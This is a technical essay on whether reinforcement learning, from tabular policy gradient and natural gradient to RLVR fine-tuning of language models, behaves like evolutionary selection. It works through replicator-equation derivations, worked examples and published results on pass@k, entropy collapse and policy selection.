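Each state of a tabular learner corresponds to its own population, as in the two-state games described earlier. *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games* (Barfuss, Donges and Kurths, 2018) derives equations for such learners by assuming that agents collect unlimited experience between policy changes. It covers Q-learning, actor-critic learning and SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that values the next state by the action the agent actually takes there.

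For Q-learning, Barfuss (2021), in *Dynamical systems as a level of cognitive analysis of multi-agent learning*, gives an update equivalent to this one for the probability of action i in state s:

xₛᵢ → xₛᵢ exp(α gₛᵢ/T) / Σⱼ xₛⱼ exp(α gₛⱼ/T)

This is multiplicative weights applied in every state at once. The adjusted reward gₛᵢ combines the action's average immediate reward, the discounted value of the states the action leads to, and the rarity bonus −T ln xₛᵢ. Actor-critic learners don't have this bonus because they compare each outcome with the value of the state, which is the same for all actions.

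Even with only one agent, the populations depend on one another through the value of later states. Suppose a learner is either at a camp or at a river. At the camp it can stay, which earns 1, or walk to the river, which earns nothing. At the river it can fish, which earns 3, or rest, which earns nothing, and either way it then returns to the camp. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying at the camp for two steps is worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. Walking to the river and fishing there with probability y is worth 0.9 × 3y = 2.7y.

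Walking is therefore the better action only if the learner fishes more than about 70% of the time at the river. If it starts with even chances everywhere, walking is worth 0.38 less than staying, so selection at the camp works against it. Fishing is always better than resting, so selection at the river favours it. Once y reaches 0.9, walking is worth more than staying, by 0.37 if the policy at the camp is still even. Learning at the river has changed the fitness of walking without any change at the camp.

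The two populations affect each other only through fitness, as two species do. Learning to fish changes what walking is worth but not the numbers stored for the camp. The learner must also keep visiting the river to learn there, and Barfuss and colleagues restrict their method to environments where no state traps the agents.

State-coupled replicator dynamics, an earlier set of equations for several states, used the average reward per step as fitness. The newer equations discount future rewards because, as Barfuss points out, most learning algorithms do. They also keep the learning rate fixed, whereas Börgers and Sarin let it shrink towards zero. Unlimited experience removes the randomness, but the policy still moves in jumps, and Barfuss and colleagues warn that its behaviour can differ significantly from that of a smooth equation. In Barfuss's simulations, learners that used stored batches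 of experience came closer to the equations as the batches grew.

With two agents, two states and two actions, Barfuss and colleagues found policies that settled, cycled or moved chaotically. All three behaviors are consistent with the picture of selection, because they are coevolution among more populations, each still with its own list of types.

### Policy gradient on a table

Policy gradient methods change the parameters of a policy in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. In the simplest case the parameters are a table of numbers yᵢ, called logits, one for each action, and the softmax formula turns them into probabilities:

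xᵢ = exp(yᵢ) / Σₖ exp(yₖ)

This is the Boltzmann formula with a temperature of 1, but the logits are not estimates of value. Raising yᵢ slightly increases xᵢ at the rate xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) and reduces every other xⱼ at the rate xᵢxⱼ. The average reward f̄ therefore changes at the rate xᵢ(1 − xᵢ)fᵢ − Σ(j≠i) xᵢxⱼfⱼ, which simplifies to xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄). Gradient ascent moves each logit at this rate, so with Aᵢ for the advantage fᵢ − f̄:

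dyᵢ/dt = xᵢ Aᵢ

The growth rate of a probability is the growth rate of its logit minus the policy-weighted average over all the logits:

d ln xᵢ/dt = xᵢ Aᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼ² Aⱼ

Under the replicator equation, the logit of action i changes at rate Aᵢ. Under policy gradient, it changes at rate xᵢAᵢ, so the logits of rare actions move slowly. Softmax multiplies by xᵢ again when it converts a change in logit into a change in probability, so the factor appears twice in dxᵢ/dt.

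Suppose there are two actions whose rewards differ by 1, and the better one has probability 0.01. Its advantage is 0.99, which is also its growth rate under the replicator equation. Under policy gradient, its growth rate is 0.0099 − 0.0001 + 0.0098, or about 0.02. Russell and colleagues built this slowdown into their model of partner selection. The table shows how long the better action takes to reach a probability of one half.

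| Starting probability | Replicator equation | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 54 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 506 |
| One in a million | 13.8 | about 500,000 |

The time a better but initially rare action takes to reach a probability of one half is roughly proportional to the logarithm of its rarity under the replicator equation and to the rarity itself under policy gradient. Policy gradient is equally slow as the action's probability approaches one. Going from one half to 0.99 takes another 54 units of time, compared with 4.6 under the replicator equation.

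With two actions and fixed rewards, policy gradient and the replicator equation differ only in how fast they change the policy, but with three actions they can also differ in direction. In the earlier example with the policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and rewards of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, the replicator equation changes the probabilities at rates of −0.120, +0.048 and +0.072. Policy gradient changes them at rates of −0.044, +0.024 and +0.021. The second-best action gains more than the best one under policy gradient because the policy chooses it more often.

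Policy gradient can also change the ratio between two equally good actions, which the replicator equation keeps constant. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves that this ratio shifts toward the more common action as long as a worse alternative remains. For example, if two equally good actions start with probabilities 0.4 and 0.2, and a worse one starts at 0.4, the good actions are at about 0.84 and 0.14 by the time the worse one has fallen to 0.02. Their ratio has risen from 2 to about 6, with no noise and no difference in reward.

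Barzdukas and colleagues leave open how far this goes. For a tabular policy, the policy ends up entirely on whichever of the two equally good actions was more common at the start. Their proof shows that the difference between exp(−yᵢ) for these two actions never changes. The policy-weighted advantages add up to zero, so the sum of all the logits is also constant. As the worse action's logit falls without limit, at least one good action's logit must therefore rise without limit, which sends its exp(−yᵢ) to zero. This can only happen to the more common action, because the other action's exp(−yᵢ) always stays larger by the same fixed amount.

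### When the best action changes

The slowness matters most when rewards change, as they do whenever other agents are learning. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, show this in a game of Matching Pennies against an opponent that plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. They measure regret, which is the total reward of the best single action in hindsight minus the learner's own total. Regret stays nearly constant with multiplicative weights however long the game lasts, but with policy gradient it grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, even with the best step size for each game length.

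Giving the learner a third action, which always forfeits the round, made the regret of policy gradient grow in proportion to the length of the game, even though no sensible player would use that action. The regret of multiplicative weights stayed constant.

Suppose that just after the opponent switches, the learner plays heads with probability 0.98, tails with probability 0.01 and forfeits with probability 0.01. Heads and forfeiting now both earn −1, and tails earns 1.

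| Growth rate | Heads | Tails | Forfeit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator equation | −0.02 | +1.98 | −0.02 |
| Policy gradient | −0.001 | +0.039 | +0.019 |

Forfeiting has a below-average payoff, yet policy gradient makes it more likely, with its probability rising about half as fast as that of the winning action. This happens because the learner is mostly lowering the logit of heads, which shifts probability to both of the other actions. The replicator equation never increases the share of a type that is less fit than average, so policy gradient differs from it in more than speed.

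Hennes and colleagues also prove that policy gradient is exactly the combination of two steps. The first is a small step along the replicator equation, which gives a target policy. The second is one gradient step on the logits, which moves the learner's policy closer to that target. This single step on the logits falls far short of the target when the action that should grow is rare, so the result does not mean that policy gradient approximates the replicator equation.

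### Natural gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics

Ordinary gradient ascent treats a change of 1 in any logit as equally large, even though that change hardly alters the policy when the action is very rare and alters it a great deal when the action has a probability of one half. Natural gradient ascent measures a step by how much the policy changes, so it takes larger steps in the logits of rare actions.

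The measure it uses is the Fisher information matrix, F. For a softmax table, its entries are xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) on the diagonal and −xᵢxⱼ elsewhere. These are the same rates that appeared in the derivation of policy gradient, so the ordinary gradient equals F multiplied by the list of rewards f. Natural gradient multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of F, which leaves:

dyᵢ/dt = fᵢ

Strictly, F has no inverse, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the policy. The logit update is therefore ambiguous only by a constant added to every logit, which has no effect on the policy. Each logit now changes at a rate equal to its action's reward, so the growth rate of each probability is fᵢ − f̄. As Barzdukas and colleagues note, this is exactly the replicator equation.

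Computing the inverse of F is practical for a short table but not for a large network, since a million parameters would need a matrix with a trillion entries. Hennes and colleagues proposed a shortcut called Neural Replicator Dynamics. It moves the parameters to raise each logit in proportion to its action's advantage, using each parameter's effect on the logits rather than on the probabilities, as policy gradient does. The change takes one line of code. On a table, the method is identical to multiplicative weights, and with a neural network it amounts to using natural gradient for the final softmax and ordinary gradient for everything before it.

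#### Tests in games

Hennes and colleagues compared Neural Replicator Dynamics with policy gradient. They measured how much the players could still gain in total by switching to their best replies, which is zero at a Nash equilibrium. For a biased version of rock-paper-scissors, they solved the equations for both methods from 100 random starting points. The time-averaged policies approached the equilibrium under Neural Replicator Dynamics but stopped improving under policy gradient.

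Under the replicator equation, the logarithm of the ratio between two actions' probabilities changes at the rate fᵢ − fⱼ. If the policy keeps moving but no probability approaches zero, this logarithm has no long-term trend, so both actions must earn the same on average. Because payoffs in a two-player game are linear in the opponent's probabilities, the average policies then form an equilibrium. Under policy gradient, the corresponding rate is xᵢAᵢ − xⱼAⱼ. Even when this rate averages zero, the two actions can still earn different amounts on average.

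Neural Replicator Dynamics also did better when Hennes and colleagues changed one payoff in rock-paper-scissors from 20 to 0 and back at intervals of 1,000 steps. They then tried the same nine step sizes for both methods in Leduc poker, a small card game with 936 situations where a player must act, with the policies still stored in a table. Neural Replicator Dynamics approached equilibrium faster and came closer to it.

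The remaining tests used neural networks with two layers of 128 units, in Leduc poker, the even simpler Kuhn poker and the bidding game Goofspiel. Hennes and colleagues trained 40 networks per method, reversed the sign of all rewards every 330,000 steps, and added an entropy bonus to both methods to make the current policy settle. In all three games, Neural Replicator Dynamics approached equilibrium faster, ended closer to it and depended less on the strength of the bonus. The results show that removing the factor xᵢ helps a network adapt, but they do not test whether the network's policy follows the replicator equation.

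#### Noise from sampled actions

*OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library of games for learning research, lists as a practical benefit of Neural Replicator Dynamics that its updates are not weighted by the policy. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics with Capped Implicit Exploration* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) later showed that this property also has a drawback. A learner that sees only the reward of the action it took has to divide that reward by the action's probability, to make up for how seldom it takes the action. Policy gradient then multiplies by the same probability, which cancels the division. Neural Replicator Dynamics does not, so a reward of 1 for an action with probability 0.01 raises its logit by 100 times the learning rate.

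Frequency-adjusted Q-learning has the same difficulty, and Morrill and colleagues make a similar compromise with a method that lies between policy gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics in this respect. Hennes and colleagues reduce the problem by training a second network, the critic, to estimate the value of every action, including those the learner did not take. A Cross learner does not have the problem because it never divides by a probability.

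### Shared parameters

In a neural network, no parameter belongs to a single action. Let θ be the list of all the parameters, and let ∇ln xᵢ be the gradient of ln xᵢ, the list of rates at which ln xᵢ changes with each parameter. The gradient of the average reward is then Σⱼ xⱼ fⱼ ∇ln xⱼ. Subtracting f̄ from every reward leaves this sum unchanged because the probabilities always add up to one, so gradient ascent moves the parameters as follows:

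dθ/dt = Σⱼ xⱼ Aⱼ ∇ln xⱼ

The growth rate of action i is the inner product of this motion with ∇ln xᵢ, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results:

d ln xᵢ/dt = Σⱼ xⱼ Aⱼ Kᵢⱼ, where Kᵢⱼ = ∇ln xᵢ · ∇ln xⱼ

The number Kᵢⱼ measures how much a parameter change that raises ln xⱼ also raises ln xᵢ. For a softmax table, substituting Kᵢⱼ gives the policy gradient equation above. The replicator equation requires each action's growth to depend only on its own advantage, apart from terms shared by all actions. In a network, Kᵢⱼ depends on how the network computes its outputs, and a reward for one action can raise or lower the probability of any other action.

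#### A poor action that grows

A small example separates the effect of sharing from the slowness of policy gradient. A robot can push a door gently, push it hard or wait, for rewards of 1, 0.45 and 0.05 respectively. It starts by choosing all three equally often, so the average reward is 0.5, which puts pushing hard slightly below average. The advantages are +0.5, −0.05 and −0.45.

A network with a unit for pushing might have one parameter that raises the logits of both pushes together, in addition to a separate parameter for each action. The shared parameter rises at a rate equal to the sum of the two pushes' policy-weighted advantages, 0.167 − 0.017 = 0.15. The logit of pushing hard therefore rises at 0.133, because its own parameter lowers it at 0.017 and the shared one raises it at 0.15. The average of all three logits rises at only 0.1, so the probability of pushing hard grows at a rate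 of 0.033.

The table compares this network with a tabular policy that has three logits, and with a network that has only the shared parameter and responds the same way to both pushes.

| Parameters | Method | Push gently | Push hard | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for each action | natural gradient or Neural Replicator Dynamics | +0.500 | −0.050 | −0.450 |
| One for each action | policy gradient | +0.167 | −0.017 | −0.150 |
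| One for each action, one shared | policy gradient | +0.217 | +0.033 | −0.250 |
| One for each action, one shared | Neural Replicator Dynamics | +0.650 | +0.100 | −0.750 |
| One for each action, one shared | natural gradient | +0.500 | −0.050 | −0.450 |
| Only the shared one | policy gradient | +0.050 | +0.050 | −0.100 |
| Only the shared one | natural gradient | +0.225 | +0.225 | −0.450 |

The probability of pushing hard falls when the three actions share no parameters. When pushing hard shares a parameter with the best action, policy gradient raises its probability, and Neural Replicator Dynamics raises it three times as fast. Despite its name, Neural Replicator Dynamics follows the replicator equation only when the policy is a table with a separate entry for each action.

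If each action also has its own parameter, the rise in pushing hard is temporary. Once the robot rarely waits, further learning depends on how the rewards for the two pushes compare, and pushing hard declines. With only the shared parameter, the robot ends up pushing hard half the time and earning 0.725 on average, although it could have earned 1.

When breeders select animals for one trait, other traits that tend to occur with it also change. Selection acts on the whole animal, so these other traits change without being selected themselves. Actions in a neural network are linked in a similar way, because the learner cannot change the probability of one action without changing parameters that other actions depend on.

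The table also shows that the current policy and rewards no longer determine how the policy will change. Every row starts from the same probabilities and rewards, yet the probabilities change at different rates. Ordinary Q-learning has a similar defect, since its next policy depends on the level of its estimates. A network's next policy depends on Kᵢⱼ, which changes with the parameters, so no equation written only in probabilities and rewards can predict it.

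Having a large number of actions does not cause these departures from the replicator equation. Learners in Galstyan's continuous-action model choose among infinitely many actions, but each action has its own estimate, and a replicator-type equation still holds.

#### Rewards in other states

With several states, the sum over actions includes every action in every state, weighted by how often the learner visits that state. For actions in different states, Kᵢⱼ is zero if the policy is stored as a table but usually nonzero if it is a neural network, so in a network a reward in one state changes the policy in another.

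Suppose a robot can push or wait at two kinds of door. Wooden doors make up 90% of those it meets, and pushing them earns 1 more than waiting. Glass doors make up the other 10%, and pushing them earns 1 less. A single parameter sets the logit of pushing at both, and the robot starts with even chances of pushing and waiting. At a glass door, the advantage of pushing is −0.5, so the replicator equation applied to glass doors alone would make pushing less likely. But the shared parameter rises at a rate of 0.25 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.2, so the probability of pushing at glass doors grows at a relative rate of 0.1. Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built an effect of this kind into language models, which stopped answering questions with one label after training on the same questions with another.

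Sharing is also the reason for using a network. A robot that has learned to push many wooden doors will push a new one without learning again, whereas a tabular learner would start from nothing. This generalisation is useful when similar situations reward similar actions and harmful when they do not. Either way, an action can become common without ever earning a reward itself, which cannot happen to a type that grows only by reproducing.

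#### What natural gradient can repair

Natural gradient restored the replicator equation for the network that had a parameter for each action as well as the shared one, but not for the network with only the shared parameter. In general, natural gradient replaces the true advantages with the closest ones the network can represent.

To see why, consider all the ways the parameters could move. A motion v changes ln xᵢ at the rate v · ∇ln xᵢ, and the replicator equation asks for this rate to equal Aᵢ for every action. A network with few parameters cannot satisfy all these demands at once. The best compromise, with each action weighted by its probability, is the v that minimises:

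Σᵢ xᵢ (Aᵢ − v · ∇ln xᵢ)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives F v = Σᵢ xᵢ Aᵢ ∇ln xᵢ, where F is the network's Fisher information matrix, Σᵢ xᵢ (∇ln xᵢ)(∇ln xᵢ)ᵀ. The right-hand side is the ordinary gradient, so v is the natural gradient. The policy then follows:

d ln xᵢ/dt = Âᵢ

Here Âᵢ is the fitted advantage. It averages zero over the policy, as a true advantage does, so the equation has the form of a replicator equation in which an action's fitness is the fitness the network can represent. In the example with only the shared parameter, the network must give both pushes the same advantage. The best fit is the average of +0.5 and −0.05, which is 0.225.

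The fit weights each door by how often the robot visits it. With a single parameter, the difference between pushing and waiting must be the same at both kinds of door, and the best compromise is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8. Pushing therefore gets a fitted advantage of +0.4 at both. At glass doors, the probability of pushing grows four times as fast as under ordinary policy gradient, although the true advantage there is −0.5. Natural gradient removes the distortion that comes from measuring distance in parameter space, but it cannot make a network treat states differently when its parameters don't allow it.

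A large enough network could fit the advantages in any limited set of states, and the natural gradient would then give the replicator equation in each of them. But most problems that need a neural network have far more possible states than the network has parameters. Inverting F exactly also takes too much computation for such networks.

### Selection among parameter vectors

Someone could accept these derivations and still argue that learning in a network is evolution with different units. The competing types would be complete sets of parameters, and an action's probability would be a trait of the network, as speed is a trait of an animal.

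The Price equation supports the reply. Imagine a large population of networks whose parameters differ slightly at random from a central vector θ, independently and with the same small variance σ² in each parameter. Each network leaves copies in proportion to 1 + c(R − R̄), where R is the average reward of its policy, R̄ is the mean of R over the population, and c sets the strength of selection. To a first approximation, selection then changes the population's mean of ln xᵢ by:

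Cov(w, ln xᵢ) ≈ cσ² Σⱼ xⱼ Aⱼ Kᵢⱼ

Apart from the constant cσ², this is the equation for policy gradient with shared parameters. Across the population of networks, σ²Kᵢⱼ is approximately the covariance between ln xᵢ and ln xⱼ, which gives Kᵢⱼ a natural meaning it lacked when the competitors were actions. Pushing hard becomes more common because networks that push hard slightly more often than others also tend to push gently slightly more often.

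In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2021) proved a related result for a process that a computer can run. The process makes a small random change to all the weights of a network, then keeps or rejects the change depending on how it affects the error. In the limit of small changes, this is equivalent to gradient descent on the error with added random noise, and the average over many independent runs follows gradient descent without the noise. This happens because every random change is as likely as its exact opposite. If the process rejects harmful changes more often than helpful ones, the changes it keeps average out to a small step down the gradient.

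Evolution strategies use the same principle on purpose. The program makes many copies of a network, adds random noise to each copy's parameters and measures each copy's reward. It then moves the original parameters towards the noise of the copies that did well and away from that of the copies that did badly. When the noise is small, the expected move follows the gradient of the reward. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used the method to fine-tune language models with billions of parameters, a size at which many researchers had expected random noise to fail.

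These results are sound, but they establish a different correspondence from the one in Mintz and Fu's sentence. Börgers and Sarin's theorem matches one agent to a population of strategies, whereas in Whitelam and colleagues' result the agent is a single individual and its strategies are not types. Treating agents as the units of selection therefore means giving up the claim that strategies inside an agent undergo selection.

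Whitelam and colleagues' result also applies to gradient descent on any error, not only to learning from reward. It covers, for example, a network that learns to predict house prices from examples. If the result makes reinforcement learning a form of evolution, it does the same for almost all training of neural networks.

The population in the Price calculation is also imaginary. Policy gradient stores a single parameter vector, and it matches selection only if the imaginary networks are scattered afresh around that vector, equally in all directions, after every step. Variation in real populations isn't reset this way, because selection reduces it and inheritance determines what remains. A different scatter gives a different learning rule. If the covariance of the parameters is the inverse of F, for example, the same calculation gives natural gradient.

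Evolution strategies actually create noisy copies of the network, and each copy affects the next parameter vector according to the reward it earned. If a population of learners trained this way and also reproduced, selection would act at two levels, among the noisy copies within each learner and among the learners themselves. The units of selection at the lower level would be complete, slightly different networks, each with a policy for every state.

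## Whether reinforcement learning in language models acts like selection

A language model is a neural network that writes text in small pieces called tokens. At each position it gives every possible next token a probability, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Developers first train the network to predict text, which produces a base model, and often apply reinforcement learning afterwards. Most studies of whether this reinforcement learning acts like selection use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a program checks each answer to a mathematics or coding problem and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise.

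The selection hypothesis treats each prompt as a population in which the types are possible answers and their shares are their probabilities. On this view, training raises the shares of rewarded answers that are already present. A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples several answers to a prompt and subtracts their mean reward from each reward, a comparison with the average that the replicator equation also makes. It then divides by the standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

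Most researchers describe this process as sharpening or amplification, and reading it as selection is an interpretation. An exception is *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which describes GRPO with error-free rewards as "pure selection" that moves probability from below-average to above-average types. The "fitness" in its equation is an answer's advantage multiplied by its probability, so this is the equation for tabular policy gradient. Only a related method, which penalises large changes to the policy, gives the replicator equation when steps are small.

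### What the hypothesis predicts

If training only selects among existing answers, three things should follow:

- Gains should come mainly on problems that the base model already solves some of the time.
- The variety of answers should fall.
- Little that is new should appear unless something other than reward supplies it.

Softmax gives every answer some probability, but a model can learn only from answers it samples. If it solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts will contain a correct answer.

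If each prompt had its own separate population of answers, training would never make a problem harder to solve. Correct answers earn at least the average reward, so their total share cannot fall, although policy gradient may favour some correct answers over others. Problems outside the training set would not change at all, so any effect on them must come through shared parameters.

### Many attempts at the same problem

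Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the first prediction in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the proportion of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2%, and training changes these figures to 90% and 0%. Average first-try accuracy rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost always solves both, while the trained model solves only one.

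Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems involving images. Trained models did better on the first try, but base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. On AIME24, a set of competition problems, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved.

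Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had solved 25 of the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 24 of those had at least one valid line of reasoning. The base model also gave the trained model's answers a high probability, but they checked only two problems.

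One of their results contradicts the idea that each prompt has its own separate population. First-try accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the proportion solved in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. Selection within each prompt would not cause that fall, but parameters shared across prompts could. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) supports this explanation. Training only on the hardest group of problems raised pass@256 above the base model's level, while training only on easier groups could lower it, and the decline was larger when the problems were easier.

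Ordinary training has both effects. The same paper found that some problems the model could not initially solve in 256 attempts became solvable, but that losses increasingly offset these gains. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) also found that models lost the ability to solve more problems than they gained. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) tested a method that protects a model's ability to solve problems the base model solves only occasionally. Most of the method's advantage came from not losing those problems, though the test covered one model family and two mathematics benchmarks.

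Two further studies from 2026 disagree about whether coverage, the proportion of problems solved in many attempts, rises or falls.

| Study | First try | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* | 58.0% to 61.3% | 94.5% to 96.9% in 256 attempts |
| *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account | up about 2 points | down about 3 points in 64 attempts |

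Bangera and Gupta conclude that the base model already had the knowledge. The base model's 94.5% coverage supports this for most of the problems but does not explain the further rise. They also trained simple classifiers to detect planted reasoning mistakes from the network's internal activity. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored between 0.798 and 0.840 throughout training, a range smaller than the margin of error. This stability fits selection among existing abilities, but the test covers only one kind of internal change.

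### How new answers can appear

Selection can produce new answers if it acts on the steps within an answer. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 27,000 attempts, so the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is less than 1%. If training on shorter problems raises the accuracy of each step to 90%, the model solves the long problem in 12% of attempts.

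*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls this obstacle the "Multiplicative Barrier" and argues that models overcome it by improving what they can already do. The complete answer is new in practice, but the model could already do each step. Recombination in biology also puts existing gene variants together in new ways, but a language model's answers do not exchange parts. A step that improves on one problem can improve on others because the same parameters produce it. This could not happen if each prompt had a separate population.

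Rewarding partial progress also helps. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to produce a solution that it initially gave about 0.5% of the time. Training failed with sparse rewards, but rewards for intermediate progress raised the rate to nearly 50%. The paper presents this as evidence that reinforcement learning does more than select, but selection could also explain the increase, because it can make a rare type common. An answer with a probability of 0.5% would already appear at least once in 256 samples about 72% of the time. The stronger evidence is that some trained models combined partial steps into valid solutions that differed from the ones in their earlier training examples.

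Reinforcement learning has more difficulty supplying a step that the model lacks. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) trained models on basic skills and then tested them on building KD-trees, a way of organising points in space. Building a KD-tree requires splitting a set of points along a chosen dimension, which was not among the basic skills. Transfer was weak, as the hypothesis predicts when a necessary skill is missing.

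Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the outcome depends on the base model, so the dispute has no general answer. If the model can already sample complete solutions, training amplifies them. If it can carry out the steps but cannot yet combine them, training can produce new combinations. If it lacks the steps, it has to learn them some other way. Qu studied this framework on artificial tasks with three small models, so it is still a proposal for larger ones. It explains why studies with different starting models and problems can reach opposite conclusions.

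The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a claim that long training on unfamiliar tasks leads models to new solutions. It also reports a proof that a family of algorithms cannot make progress if the base model never generates a correct answer. The two are compatible if the model becomes able to generate correct answers during training. This could happen if learning to solve easier problems changes parameters that the model also uses for harder ones.

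Sharing one network across prompts can also prevent a model from learning a rewarded answer. According to *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026), models fail to learn some examples even when they earn a positive reward on them. A rewarded answer would displace wrong ones if each prompt had its own population of answers, but in a shared network, updates for other prompts can cancel that gain.

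New variants can also come from outside the model. In distillation, a model trains on text written by a stronger one, which resembles immigration from another population. Yue and colleagues found that a distilled model solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts they tested.

### Falling entropy

*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined the second prediction by measuring the entropy of next-token predictions in 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. When nothing was done to preserve it, entropy fell sharply at the start of training and continued towards zero. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance occurred in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps.

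A simple formula fitted the relationship between performance R and entropy H:

R = −a exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. Performance cannot rise above b − a, which it reaches when entropy falls to zero. Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 steps for the Qwen2.5 models and predicted the next 200 with an average error of about one percentage point.

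The replicator equation shows when selection lowers entropy. Substituting it into the definition of entropy gives:

dH/dt = −Σᵢ xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄) ln xᵢ = −Cov(ln x, f)

Entropy falls when the more probable answers also earn higher rewards, and rises when the better answers are rare. In the three-action example from earlier sections, entropy first rises at a rate of 0.09 because the best action is the rarest. Once that action has a probability of 0.827, entropy falls at a rate of 0.06. Selection therefore reduces variety from the start in a language model whose most probable answers already tend to be the best, but not in every case.

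Cui and colleagues derive this covariance for natural gradient, and a version with the extra factor xᵢ for ordinary policy gradient. The natural-gradient formula is the selection term of the Price equation, with the log probability of an answer as the trait, though they do not present either formula in evolutionary terms. Their derivation assumes a tabular policy. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance and the fall in entropy followed similar curves, and the covariance stayed mostly positive.

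Later work found a weaker match. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found generally small correlations between the covariance and the measured change in entropy. The paper suggests this is because the theory assumes a different method of updating parameters from the one used in practice. Shared parameters may be another reason.

Entropy does not always collapse. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes training in which it grows until noise overwhelms the learning signal. Whether variety falls also depends on whether tokens or final answers are counted as the types under selection. Wu and colleagues found models whose token choices became more varied while their final answers became less so.

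If losing variety limits learning, preserving it should help. Cui and colleagues tried several ways to do this. An entropy bonus, which resembles the mutation term in Q-learning, had little effect when it was weak and made entropy explode when it was strong. An intermediate strength kept entropy stable but did not outperform the other methods. A penalty for moving away from the base model also stabilised entropy but lowered performance.

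Restraining the updates for the 0.02% to 0.2% of tokens with the highest covariance worked better. It raised the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8 to 52.2 for a 32-billion-parameter model. Variety therefore seems to matter, but adding randomness everywhere is a poor way to supply it.

Falling entropy does not account for all the lost problems. Yue and colleagues raised the sampling temperature of a trained model until its entropy matched the base model's. The trained model still solved fewer problems than the base model when both had many attempts.

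### Selection among whole policies

Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built the clearest case of selection in a language model. They first trained Gemma 3 1B, a small model, on example answers from two invented characters. Alice answered multiple-choice questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. The questions were the same under both labels. Each answer began with the character's name, and after this training the model used each name about half the time.

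Barzdukas and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning to questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers but not the name. The probability of Alice rose to almost 1. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A, close to the original model's 65%, and fell from 40% to zero on questions labelled B. Training on B instead had the opposite effect.

The table gives the results for some of their variations.

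| Variation | Accuracy on the trained questions | Accuracy on the other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model, Gemma 3 27B | 46% to 92% | 44% to 0% |
| Two different sets of questions, without labels | 17% to 34% | 37% to 0% |
| English or Chinese reasoning in place of names | 38% to 87% | 55% to 11% |

In another experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues mixed twenty policies, each of which answered questions that had one of three labels, out of six. Training on labels A, D and F selected the only policy that answered all three, and accuracy on the other labels fell to zero.

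Another mixture contained policies that answered questions dated up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. Training on questions from 2025 raised the share of answers from the policy with the 2025 cutoff to 81%, then training on questions from 2026 raised the share from the policy with the 2026 cutoff to 96%. Accuracy on questions from 2027 stayed at zero. Frequent retraining on recent tasks therefore did not prepare the model for the next year's tasks.

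The policies with cutoffs in 2025 and 2026 both answer questions from 2025, so they earn the same reward on those questions. They made up 15% and 5% of the initial examples. The replicator equation would keep their three-to-one ratio, which limits the 2025 policy to a 75% share. Policy gradient increases the lead of the more common policy, so the observed share of 81% fits policy gradient slightly better. This is weak evidence, because the model's actual starting ratio may have differed from the ratio in the examples.

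Barzdukas and colleagues call the process "policy selection". Selection acts on policies that cover many prompts, whereas in the original hypothesis it acted on separate answers. If selection had acted on the answers to each prompt separately, training on label A would not have changed the answers under label B. The effect spread to label B because the name or language at the start of an answer controlled the rest of it under both labels.

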